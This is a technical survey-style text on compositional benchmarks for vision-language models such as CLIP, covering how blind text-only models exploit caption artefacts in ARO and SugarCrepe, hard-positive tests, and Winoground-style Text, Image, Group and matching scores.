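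Newer variants of CLIP have made little progress on counting. Kargi and colleagues combined the counting and plural items from VALSE, SPEC and two other benchmarks, and compared CLIP with 18 variants. CLIP scored 34.3%, and the best variants, FSC-CLIP and the 2025 model ReadCLIP, both scored 39.0%. These scores have no single chance level because the benchmarks offer different numbers of candidates. Across the ten abilities the researchers tested, the gain from CLIP to the best variant was smallest for counting, at 4.7 points, and largest for syntax, at 14.6 points.

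### The results side by side

*CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tests models on combinations of concepts that did or did not appear in training, and on captions with different numbers of parts. Models do worse with unfamiliar combinations and longer captions, sometimes falling close to chance on the most complex ones.

VL-CheckList, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, changes one object, attribute or relation at a time. It divides attributes into colour, material, size, state and action. It also sorts objects by size and location in the picture, so researchers can check whether a model overlooks small objects or those near the edge.

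The scores in the next table come from Kargi and colleagues, who ran the same models on 16 established benchmarks and on their half-truth test. Each score is the percentage of the time a model chose the correct caption for an image, except in the counting row, which repeats the combined score given above. The last column shows the highest score among the dual encoders they compared. Some chance levels are averages, because ARO mixes items with two and five captions and the What'sUp score includes the two-caption tests that use ordinary photographs.

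| Failure | Benchmark | Chance | CLIP | Best recent dual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, attributes and relations | ARO, four tasks | 35 | 48.5 | 90.0 (ReadCLIP) |
| Wrong colour | ColorFoil | 50 | 84.2 | 93.0 (CE-CLIP) |
| Spatial relations | What'sUp, six tasks | 41.7 | 41.4 | 44.0 (ReadCLIP) |
| False detail added | Half-truths, COCO | 50 | 34.0 | 76.4 (CS-CLIP) |
| Objects, attributes and relations | VL-CheckList | 50 | 67.1 | 79.2 (CS-CLIP) |
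| Counting, existence, actions and others | VALSE | 50 | 65.4 | 77.3 (DeGLA) |
| Size, position, existence and count | SPEC | 11 to 50 | 32.7 | 36.2 (DeGLA) |
| Counting | Items from four benchmarks | mixed | 34.3 | 39.0 (ReadCLIP, FSC-CLIP) |

CLIP's ARO score here is lower than the average of about 57% implied by the 2022 results, probably because of differences in how the tasks were run or averaged. The best models in the table were all fine-tuned on COCO, and several of the benchmarks use images from COCO or Visual Genome, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the images. That familiarity hasn't helped much with spatial relations, though. ReadCLIP has the highest score on both ARO and What'sUp, but it beats chance by 55 points on ARO and by about two on What'sUp.

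## Can the compositional benchmarks be solved without looking at the image?

Many compositional benchmarks can be solved at least partly without looking at the image. A wrong caption made by swapping or shuffling words is often absurd or ungrammatical, so a blind model, which sees only the captions, can reject one like "the grass is eating the horse". In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two blind models on ten existing tasks and found that they beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine.

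A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model understands how a scene is arranged. A low score is still informative, because the model missed an answer it could have found using either the image or the text.

### Two blind models

The two blind models were Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is as common sense, and a grammar checker. Each picked the caption it scored highest. The tasks came from ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, whose wrong captions include "books the looking at people are", "olives and grape inside a plate" and "empty zebras". The table gives accuracy in percent for the ARO and VL-CheckList tasks.

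| Task | Chance | Vera | Grammar checker | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, word order, COCO | 20 | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| ARO, word order, Flickr30K | 20 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| ARO, relations | 50 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50 | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50 | 85.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

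Vera alone wins every task except VL-CheckList's objects. On CREPE's swapped captions it scores 70.8%, and the best CLIP model scores 32.7%.

The comparison covers only CLIP models. In the 2022 paper, BLIP and X-VLM scored 88% and 87% on ARO's attribute items, a little above the 83% that Vera reached without seeing the images. We therefore can't tell from their scores how much BLIP and X-VLM relied on the images.

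Vera scores only 61.7% on relations, but about 65% of those items are about left and right, where common sense is probably no help. If Vera performs at chance on those and the score is an average over items, it must get about 83% of the rest right.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, found the same weakness with generative models, which produce text from an image. They scored each caption by $P(t\mid i)$, the probability that the model would write caption $t$ for image $i$. This gave nearly perfect accuracy on ARO, but a language model that ignored the image could also solve much of it. To separate the two influences, they divided by the caption's probability without a particular image:

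$$\text{score}(t,i)=\frac{P(t\mid i)}{P(t)^{\alpha}}.$$

They estimated $P(t)$ by averaging over training images or over images of random noise. With $\alpha=0$, the score keeps the model's preference for common sentences, which helps on ARO because the wrong captions there are strange. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes that preference, which helps when the wrong caption is at least as natural as the true one. For a picture of people posing in a kitchen, for example, a model may score "people are cooking in a kitchen" above the true caption because it is the more common sentence. The correction also improved results on Flickr30K.

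### What a low score still shows

In Hsieh and colleagues' run of the COCO word-order task, the CLIP model from the shuffling experiment picked the original caption 37% of the time, compared with 74% for the grammar checker. CLIP's failure is more striking because a model could have found the original either by using the arrangement of the scene or by noticing bad grammar, and CLIP usually did neither.

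This argument has two limits. Scrambled sentences are rare in training data, so a model that fails to reject them doesn't necessarily confuse ordinary sentences. When the wrong caption is the more natural one, as in the kitchen example, a model may represent the scene correctly and still choose that caption. A better test needs wrong captions that are fluent and about as plausible as the true ones.

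### How SugarCrepe balances the captions

Hsieh and colleagues built such a test, SugarCrepe, from COCO images and captions.

1. **Writing.** ChatGPT altered each true caption, with instructions to keep it fluent and sensible. It replaced an object, attribute or relation, swapped two objects or attributes, or added an object or attribute.
2. **Checking.** The researchers compared the results with the images and removed altered captions that were still true. If "child" becomes "girl", for instance, the caption may still fit.
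3. **Balancing.** They removed items until neither Vera nor the grammar checker could tell which caption was true.

For the caption "a woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the older rules produced "a fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant". ChatGPT swapped the woman and the elephant, producing a sentence that could describe a real photograph.

For the balancing, they calculated two gaps for each item:

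$$g_1=M_1(t_{\text{true}})-M_1(t_{\text{false}}),\qquad g_2=M_2(t_{\text{true}})-M_2(t_{\text{false}}),$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two blind models' scores. They placed the items on a grid of 100 by 100 cells according to these gaps, and matched each cell with the one on the opposite side of zero. Suppose 40 items have gaps near (0.3, 0.1) and ten have gaps near (−0.3, −0.1). The procedure keeps ten of each, so a preference for the more plausible caption is right as often as it is wrong. Both blind models score between 49% and 50% on the final 7,512 items.

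CLIP's failures remain when the captions are fluent. The same small CLIP model scores 90.9% when the wrong caption replaces an object, but 69.2% when it replaces a relation, 64.0% when it swaps attributes and 61.4% when it swaps objects. The best of the 17 models reaches 74.9% on swapped attributes and 67.5% on swapped objects, while people score 99% or more on both.

The effect was larger for models trained to reject hard negatives. Hsieh and colleagues rebuilt the older tests with COCO captions and two choices per item, so the tests differed only in how the wrong captions were made. All models in the table are versions of the small CLIP model, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

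| Training | Older swaps | SugarCrepe swaps | Older replacements | SugarCrepe replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.6 | 63.3 | 75.7 | 80.8 |
| COCO | 68.8 | 70.8 | 77.1 | 84.8 |
| COCO with swapped negatives | 94.5 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| COCO with replaced negatives | 90.0 | 74.9 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, training with swapped negatives adds 25.7 points on the older benchmarks' swap tests but 5.4 on SugarCrepe's. Training with replaced negatives adds 17.5 points on the older replacement tests and 3.5 on SugarCrepe's. Both gains are about a fifth as large on SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to spot badly made captions.

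Negation is the clearest example. Some older tests made a caption false by inserting "no" or "not". If only the wrong captions contain these words, a model can succeed without looking at the image by rejecting every caption that has them. Training a model on captions negated this way raised its accuracy on them from 61.2% to 99.5%, but hardly changed its SugarCrepe scores.

### Why the balancing failed

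The balancing protects SugarCrepe only against the two blind models used to do it. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks and found that the language model LLaMA 2 and a captioning model given captions without images could still solve much of SugarCrepe. This table shows accuracy in percent on SugarCrepe, where guessing scores 50%.

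| Wrong caption | CLIP | LLaMA 2 | Blind captioner | Blind captioner tuned on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added | 77.2 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Attribute added | 68.2 | 93.6 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Object replaced | 90.9 | 46.3 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0 | 59.0 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| Relation replaced | 69.2 | 67.4 | 74.2 | 81.7 |
| Objects swapped | 61.4 | 68.7 | 75.2 | 72.4 |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0 | 69.5 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
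| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.3 |

**Length** explains much of LLaMA 2's success on the first two rows. Its score for a caption $C$ is a sum over the caption's tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$\log P(C)=\sum_{k}\log P(c_k\mid c_1,\ldots,c_{k-1}).$$

Each term is zero or negative, so extra words lower the total. Adding "and a robot toy" makes a caption both false and longer, so choosing the shorter caption is usually correct.

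Averaging over the tokens instead doesn't solve the problem. LLaMA 2 then scores 16.3% on added objects, because it usually gives the longer, false caption the higher average. Picking the caption with the lower average would score 83.7% without the image.

Plausibility also still distinguishes the correct captions from the incorrect ones after the balancing. Udandarao and colleagues tested two text models from the same family as SugarCrepe's grammar checker but trained for other tasks. The two models averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, compared with 52.7% for the checker in the same test. A larger language model, Flan-T5-XL, reached 79.5%. Hsieh and colleagues had warned that their two measures might not cover every clue a model could exploit.

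**COCO style** also helps a model pick the true caption without the image. People wrote SugarCrepe's true captions for COCO, and ChatGPT altered them to make the false ones. Training the blind captioner on COCO raises its average from 78.8% to 82.3%, still without any image input. This also casts doubt on the gains of vision-language models fine-tuned on COCO. For example, ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps by 7.6 points, and some of that may come from learning COCO's caption style.

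If a model has to choose between a photograph that matches the caption and a generated image that doesn't, it can ignore the caption and pick the image without signs of generation. This clue disappears when both images are generated, as in the benchmark ColorSwap.

In the table, CLIP clearly beats all the blind models only on replaced objects and replaced attributes. Its lead is largest for objects, so the part of its score that can't be achieved from text alone mostly reflects coarse image-text alignment.

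The blind models' scores also indicate which older tests require the image. On VALSE's balanced and small-number counting tests, no blind model scores above 53.1%, so CLIP's 62% on each seems to come from the image. On the adversarial counting test, LLaMA 2 scores 68.0% without the image, while CLIP scores 57.5% with it. The true numbers in that test are always larger than the false ones, so a blind model can succeed by favouring large numbers.

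Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, using several true or false captions per image, matching several images and captions at once, and not relying on one model to filter the items. Adding more false captions won't help if they share a flaw. ARO's word-order items have four false captions each, and the grammar checker still solves about three quarters of them.

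In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) had already tried to match true and false captions when creating them. They used the same templates for both and chose replacement words by how often they occur in the true captions. For a separate test set, they asked people to write pairs of equally plausible captions, such as one with a brown dog and one with a black dog.

### Models that reject true rewordings

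Even when the captions are perfectly balanced, a model can take another shortcut by recognising which caption was edited, since the edited caption is the false one in all the tests above. Training on hard negatives can teach a model this shortcut, because every edit it sees makes the caption false.

A test can expose the habit with hard positives, captions whose wording changes while they stay true of the image. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added one to each of 56,191 existing items:

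| Change | Original | False edit | True edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | cutting board next to pan | cutting board far from pan | cutting board near pan |
| Swap | the crouched cat and the open door | the open cat and the crouched door | the open door and the crouched cat |

The usual test checks only whether the original scores higher than the false edit. The stricter test requires both true captions to score higher:

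$$s(v,t_{\text{original}})>s(v,t_{\text{false}})\quad\text{and}\quad s(v,t_{\text{reworded}})>s(v,t_{\text{false}}).$$

The researchers also measured brittleness, the share of items where the false caption ranks between the two true ones. Random ranking gives 50% on the usual test and 33.3% on each of the other measures.

Imagine a model that always prefers the original but can't tell a true edit from a false one. It would score 100% on the usual test, 50% on the stricter one and 50% for brittleness. The usual test would therefore give it a perfect score. The results for real models on the replacement items, in percent, are:

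| Model | Usual test | Stricter test | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Trained on true and false edits | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 0 |

NegCLIP, SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP trained on hard negatives. DAC-LLM behaves much like the imaginary edit detector. It beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only two on the stricter one. Its average match score is 0.160 for the original caption, 0.134 for the false edit and 0.131 for the true edit, so a harmless rewording lowers the score slightly more than a false one does.

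The other models show a weaker effect. Kamath and colleagues say that brittleness rises after hard-negative training in almost all cases, but their table shows a rise in 10 of 14 comparisons. Five of the seven models trained this way still beat CLIP on the stricter replacement test, and six do on the stricter swap test. The training seems to have produced some real improvement, but less than the usual tests indicate.

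Some items are also questionable. The replacement set takes its false captions from VL-CheckList, so it includes absurd ones such as "woman helping fork", which a model could reject from the text alone. A few of the edits meant to keep a caption true are imprecise, such as changing "cloud above hill" to "cloud on top of hill". People still ranked the captions correctly in 97% of a sample, so such items can't explain most of the gap.

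Training on both true and false edits gave the best result in the table, 58.0%, which is still far below human performance. Training on true swaps but no true replacements helped much less with replacements.

### The same check on SugarCrepe

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) adds a second true caption to 4,757 SugarCrepe items. For example, "A tractor and two boats beside the water" is paired with "couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", and a model must rank both above a false caption that puts them far from the water. The language model Mistral 7B wrote the new captions, and two experts checked and corrected them. The dataset leaves out SugarCrepe items whose false caption adds an object or attribute, which also removes the items with the strongest length clue.

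A preference for COCO's style helps less on SugarCrepe++, because a language model wrote the second true caption as well as the false one. Chance accuracy is 33.3%, down from 50% on SugarCrepe, so scores should fall somewhat even if the models have no new weakness. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on SugarCrepe, then on SugarCrepe++.

| Model | Objects swapped | Attributes swapped | Relation replaced |
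|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.2 / 45.2 | 65.0 / 45.2 | 70.5 / 56.3 |
| ALBEF | 63.2 / 28.9 | 69.3 / 36.8 | 77.6 / 47.8 |
| X-VLM | 64.9 / 31.1 | 74.0 / 36.5 | 77.5 / 46.2 |
| BLIP | 66.2 / 47.4 | 76.3 / 60.6 | 68.4 / 56.8 |
| NegCLIP | 75.4 / 55.3 | 76.9 / 58.0 | 74.5 / 52.3 |

ALBEF and X-VLM beat CLIP on all five types of SugarCrepe item that the paper compares, but score below it on all five in SugarCrepe++. The change in ranking matters more than the drop in scores, because the lower chance level in SugarCrepe++ could explain lower scores but not a different ranking. People score between 96.7% and 100%.

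Dumpala and colleagues report that both NegCLIP and SVLC do better than CLIP on the new test. Their figures support this only for NegCLIP, which leads on four of the five types, while SVLC trails CLIP on four. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) also found that methods trained on specially made hard negatives lose substantially on SugarCrepe++. But *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), whose method trains on both hard positives and hard negatives, reports gains across several versions of CLIP.

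The new captions also allow a text-only test of whether the vectors of the two true captions are closer to each other than either is to the false one. CLIP passes on only 19.7% of the swapped-object items, below the 33.3% expected by chance. The false caption shares most of its words with the original, and CLIP's text encoder places the two captions close together even though their meanings differ.

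### Text-only balancing in 2026

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, balance their benchmark, SCoDA, more strictly. Each false caption replaces one object, attribute or relation. The researchers first discard replacements that make the caption much more or less likely according to two language models. They then remove items in small batches until Vera, GPT-2 and a grammar checker all perform close to chance.

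In the part of SCoDA with two captions per item, before balancing, Vera scored the true caption higher in up to 72% of cases and GPT-2 in up to 75%. After balancing, all three blind models did so in 48% to 52% of cases. Balancing left only 27% to 45% of the items, depending on the caption type. In a sample, people still chose correctly about 94% of the time.

CLIP scores about 68% on the balanced full captions and NegCLIP about 71%. CLIP is therefore still weak after three text-only shortcuts are removed, and NegCLIP's training helps only a little. But SugarCrepe also looked balanced until someone tried a different blind model, so the best check on SCoDA would be to test it with a strong text model that wasn't used in the filtering.

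What'sUp, the set of photographs with objects in four positions, doesn't need such filtering. Each of the four captions is true of exactly one of the four photographs. A blind model has to give the same answer for all four, so it scores exactly 25% however good it is at judging text. *CompoSET* (2026) points out that adding matched images also tests whether a model can tell two similar scenes apart, which false captions can't test.

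## What do tests with two images and two captions add?

Adding a second image that matches the other caption rules out text-only shortcuts, because a model that ignores the images picks the same caption for both and gets one wrong. The second image also allows the reverse test, in which the model picks the right image for each caption, as in text-to-image retrieval.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the strict scoring that most of these tests use. Models often score below chance on it, and researchers disagree about what these low scores mean.

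### Text, Image and Group scores

Suppose caption A is true of image 1 and caption B is true of image 2. The model computes a similarity for each of the four combinations, and an item can pass in three ways:

$$\text{Text:}\quad s_{1A}>s_{1B}\ \text{ and }\ s_{2B}>s_{2A}$$

$$\text{Image:}\quad s_{1A}>s_{2A}\ \text{ and }\ s_{2B}>s_{1B}$$

$$\text{Group:}\quad \text{both Text and Image}$$

The Text score is the share of items where the model picks the right caption for each image, and the Image score is the share where it picks the right image for each caption. Here is a made-up item, with the true pairs in bold:

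| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | **0.30** | 0.29 |
| Image 2 | 0.26 | **0.27** |

The Text metric compares the scores within each row. The item passes because caption A scores higher for image 1 and caption B scores higher for image 2. The Image metric compares the scores within each column. Caption A correctly scores higher with image 1, but caption B also scores higher with image 1 (0.29) than with image 2 (0.27). The item therefore fails Image and Group, although the right caption scored higher for both images.

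The usual chance levels assume that the four similarities are independent random numbers. Passing Text requires two correct comparisons that use different similarities, so the probability is ½ × ½, or 25%. The same holds for Image. Passing Group requires the two true pairs to have the two highest similarities. Each of the six possible choices of two similarities is equally likely to be the top two, so the probability is 1/6, or 16.7%. This is higher than 25% × 25% because Text and Image use the same four similarities, and passing one makes passing the other more likely.

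A model that can't tell which caption goes with which image can score below these levels. It gets 0% on Text and Group if it ignores the images, and 0% on Image and Group if it ignores the captions.

### Winoground

Four specialists in language and vision wrote Winoground's 400 items and searched Getty Images for matching photographs. The two captions in an item have the same words or word parts in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The swap moves relation words, which here include verbs, adjectives and prepositions, in 233 items. It moves objects in 141 items and both in 26.

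For the human scores, crowd workers saw one image and one caption at a time and answered whether they matched. At least ten people judged each combination, and the share who said yes was its similarity score. The table gives scores in percent for some of the 19 model versions tested.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
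| FLAVA, with joint processing | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| UNITER, large | 38.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| LXMERT | 19.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| VSE++, trained on COCO | 22.8 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

No model reached chance on Image or Group. Two older models, VSE++ and VSRN, tested in versions trained on COCO or Flickr30K, also scored below chance on Text. Every model scored higher on Text than on Image.

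Some items use two photographs from the same series, usually with the same people, background and lighting. On these, 12 of the 19 model versions had a Group score of 0%. Thrush and colleagues take this as a sign that the models always choose the same image for both captions, or the same caption for both images.

### What else a Winoground item can require

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) went through all 400 items and labelled those that are unusually easy or that require something besides composition. An item can have several labels.

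| Label | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Not compositional | 30 | The swapped words change their meaning, as in idioms and compounds such as "banana split" |
| Ambiguous | 46 | A caption fits both images or neither until one sees the alternative |
| Visually difficult | 38 | The deciding detail is small, blurred or in the background |
| Unusual image | 56 | The scene is unrealistic or very rare |
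| Unusual text | 50 | The wording is awkward, as in "the water rests below the sail" |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The item needs common sense or knowledge, such as which animals are cold-blooded |
| None of these | 171 | |

Complex reasoning alone accounts for 19.5% of the items, and *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) also cites this share as a weakness of the test. On the 38 visually difficult items, CLIP scores 0% on Image and Group. If CLIP can't detect the detail that decides the match, we can't infer from its failure how it handles word order.

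These problems don't explain all the failures. Diwan and colleagues found that the three models they tested also did badly on the 171 items without a label. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only on the 30 items that aren't compositional, whose captions look alike but describe different things.

They also used Winoground for ordinary retrieval, with all 800 images or all 800 captions in one pool. CLIP ranked the right image in its top ten (R@10) for 81.3% of the captions and the right caption in its top ten for 78.4% of the images. Yet in the same paper, its Group score on the same images and captions was 9.5%. R@10 can be high even when a model usually fails to match the pairs, because an item's two images can both be in the top ten and the model doesn't have to choose between them.

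The retrieval results also show that some failures are more basic than confusing the two images in a pair. A model that always ranked the right pair of images above all others, but in random order, would have an R@2 of 100%. CLIP's text-to-image R@2 was only 54.4%, so images from unrelated items often ranked above the right one. LXMERT had the right image in its top ten for only 26.5% of the captions. Its low Winoground scores are weak evidence about composition, because it often fails to retrieve the right scene.

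In another experiment, Diwan and colleagues added reworded versions of each caption, so the captions for an item's two images no longer had to use all the same words. CLIP's Group score rose only from 9.5% to 9.75%, so the similar wording of the captions is probably not the main difficulty.

### Later benchmarks with contrasting images

ColorSwap uses the same format for 300 items that test whether a model matches each colour to the right object. BiVLC extends SugarCrepe by generating an image for each false caption. Cola, a benchmark for compositional text-to-image retrieval, also provides contrasting images.

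*CompoSET* tested the same models on several of these sets and reports a Group score for CLIP of 8.7% on ColorSwap but 47.2% on BiVLC. BiVLC's scores may be much higher partly because many of the SugarCrepe captions it uses replace or add an object, which a model can detect by coarse alignment. In ColorSwap, the colours and objects stay the same, and only which object has which colour changes.

In most of these benchmarks, the two images of an item also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the captions. The photograph of grass in a mug may have a different background, camera angle and lighting from the one of a mug in grass. In Winoground, BiVLC, ColorSwap and two similar sets, about 97% of the pixels differ between the two images on average. What'sUp is an exception, at about 11%, because its photographs show the same two objects in different positions.

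### CompoSET changes one thing at a time

*CompoSET* edits one element of a scene and keeps the rest fixed. Its 1,776 items come from 80 scenes, with about 22 edits per scene. An edit changes 8% of the pixels on average.

1. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an everyday scene with many objects, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew it.
2. Claude proposed edits of 16 types, covering appearance, number, position, and actions or states.
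3. The image generator redrew the scene, with instructions to change only the chosen element.
4. Claude wrote a caption for each version at three lengths. A short pair might be "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin", and the longer ones add more of the scene.
5. One of the researchers checked every item and discarded 511 of the 2,287 attempted edits, for example because another object had moved.

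All 22 dual encoders scored below the chance level of 16.7% on Group. The best, the largest version of SigLIP-2, scored 13.9%. This doesn't look like sampling error, since the 95% confidence intervals for all 22 models are entirely below chance.

Some edits change one property of one object. Others swap properties between two objects, as in ARO's attribute items, so that only which object has which property changes. The table gives Group scores in percent for four of the models. DreamLIP is a dual encoder trained on detailed captions.

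| Edit | CLIP ViT-B/32 | NegCLIP | SigLIP-2, largest | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour changed | 20.4 | 30.6 | 36.2 | 52.4 |
| Two colours swapped | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| One material changed | 1.7 | 4.3 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Two materials swapped | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| One object replaced | 5.9 | 7.3 | 29.7 | 8.3 |
| Number changed | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| One object moved | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
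| All edits | 4.4 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 13.7 |

Across the 22 models, Group scores range from 17% to 52% for changed colours. For swapped colours, every model except DreamLIP scores at most 5.8%. Both kinds of edit use the same scenes and scoring, so the difference in scores is good evidence that the models respond more to which colours are present than to which object has which colour.

The paper also concludes that recent progress on composition is probably an artefact of how earlier benchmarks were built. Its results support this only in part. The same models score at or below chance on Winoground and What'sUp, so scores on those two benchmarks were never evidence of much progress. Scores on BiVLC did suggest progress, but BiVLC differs from CompoSET both in its kinds of edits and in how similar its images are. CompoSET is harder on both counts, so the comparison can't show which difference matters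 more.

Models may also fail because they miss a change to one object among many. An object detector found an average of 20.7 objects in a CompoSET scene, compared with 5.1 in a Winoground image. That would help to explain why CLIP scores only 5.9% on replaced objects, a type of change it usually detects in SugarCrepe. Longer captions lower the scores of most of the dual encoders by another two or three points, probably because the words about the edit make up less of the text.

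CompoSET has other limits. All its images are synthetic and come from one generator, so the results may not carry over fully to photographs. Only one person reviewed the items, so agreement between reviewers wasn't measured. In a separate check of 300 pairs, an AI model flagged possible unintended changes and a person verified them, which confirmed such changes in two pairs. Edits to roles, poses and actions change 21% to 31% of the pixels, so the scene stays less constant in those pairs than the average suggests.

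### Removing what the two captions share

In the made-up item, the model chose the right caption for both images and still failed Group, because image 1 scored higher than image 2 with both captions. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measured how often this happens to real models. Their method, mean-erasure, removes from the image vectors whatever the two captions have in common:

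1. Average the two caption vectors, which both have length one.
2. From each image vector, subtract the part that points in the direction of this average.
3. Rescale the image vectors to length one and compute the cosine scores as usual.

If $\hat{c}$ is the caption average scaled to length one, the second step turns an image vector $v$ into

$$v'=v-(v\cdot\hat{c})\,\hat{c}.$$

This can't change which caption scores higher for an image. That ranking depends only on the difference between the caption vectors, which is at right angles to their average because the vectors have equal length. Rescaling multiplies both of the image's scores by the same positive number, so it keeps their order.

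Before rescaling, mean-erasure amounts to subtracting each image's average score from its two scores. In the example the averages are 0.295 and 0.265, which leaves:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | **0.005** | −0.005 |
| Image 2 | −0.005 | **0.005** |

Now all four comparisons are correct. Mean-erasure has the same effect on every item that passes Text. It gives each image a positive score with its own caption and a negative score with the other, so each caption also scores higher with its own image. The Group score after mean-erasure therefore equals the original Text score.

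On Winoground, this raises the Group score of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 9% to 31% without changing any caption choice. Five versions of CLIP and SigLIP gain 21 to 27 points. On ColorSwap, the gains are 24 to 33 points. A large part of the low Group scores therefore comes from comparing scores across images, not from choosing the wrong caption.

Mean-erasure also raises the chance baseline for Group from 16.7% to 25%, because Group then requires only what Text requires. CLIP's 31% is six points above chance. In the other 69% of items, CLIP prefers the wrong caption for at least one image, and mean-erasure can't correct that.

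The method also depends on having both captions. When Anudeep and Poddar removed the average of an unrelated caption pair instead, CLIP's Group score fell to 7%. An ordinary search has no matching pair of captions, so they tried estimating the average from captions the model retrieved for each image. The Group score was 14.5% with two retrieved captions and 8.75% with 16, slightly below the original score. The failure in the example is therefore a real one for retrieval, because a user who searched with caption B would get image 1.

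### Scoring the whole pairing

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, proposed a more lenient score. It adds up the similarities for each of the two possible pairings and counts the item as correct if the true pairing has the higher total:

$$s_{1A}+s_{2B}>s_{1B}+s_{2A}.$$

The example passes because the correct pairing scores 0.57 and the swapped pairing scores 0.55. A random model passes half the time because there are only two pairings. The result doesn't change if one image scores higher with both captions, or one caption scores higher with both images, because each pairing includes both images and both captions.

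Anudeep and Poddar report this score alongside their own for Winoground. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Group | Group after mean-erasure | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 9.0 | 31.0 | 64.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 7.3 | 28.3 | 65.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 8.3 | 35.0 | 66.3 |
| SigLIP, base | 10.3 | 33.0 | 67.3 |
| SigLIP, SO400M | 12.3 | 37.3 | 70.0 |

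Every model is below chance on Group and above chance on matching. CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 64.5% on matching, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 69%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the model matches some items reliably and guesses on the rest, this score corresponds to reliably matching 29% of them. CLIP has some information about which caption belongs to which image, but not enough for most items.

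Zhu and colleagues argue that the Group score systematically underestimates what models can do. On Winoground, SigLIP's base version scores 10.25% on Group and 67% on matching. On ColorSwap, it scores 30.3% and 88%. They point out that fine-tuning a model on the pairing it has already chosen can turn a correct matching into a Group pass. The generative model GPT-4.1 reaches 91.4% on Winoground this way, which they describe as the first result above human performance on that benchmark.

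That comparison favours the model. The human figure of 85.5% is a Group score from people who judged one image and one caption at a time, whereas the matching method uses both images and both captions and assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one image. Thrush and colleagues suspected that people would also score substantially higher if they saw the whole item. Part of the jump from 10.25% to 67% also comes from the change of task, which raises the score for random guessing from 16.7% to 50%.

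### What a Group score below chance shows

On Winoground, CLIP's Group score is well below chance, yet its matching scores are higher for the right assignment in 64.5% of items. Very low scores on swapped colours are therefore not enough to support the conclusion in CompoSET's paper that encoders "systematically prefer the wrong assignment rather than guess".

Anudeep and Poddar also give a breakdown of the four scores that makes the reason clearer. Apart from their overall average, the scores depend on three quantities:

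$$h=\tfrac14(s_{1A}-s_{1B}-s_{2A}+s_{2B}),$$

$$r=\tfrac14(s_{1A}+s_{1B}-s_{2A}-s_{2B}),$$

$$c=\tfrac14(s_{1A}-s_{1B}+s_{2A}-s_{2B}).$$

Here $h$ measures the preference for the true pairing, $r$ is the advantage that image 1 has with both captions, and $c$ is the advantage that caption A has with both images. The pass conditions become simple:

| Score | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Text | $h>\lvert c\rvert$ |
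| Image | $h>\lvert r\rvert$ |
| Group | $h>\lvert c\rvert$ and $h>\lvert r\rvert$ |
| Matching | $h>0$ |

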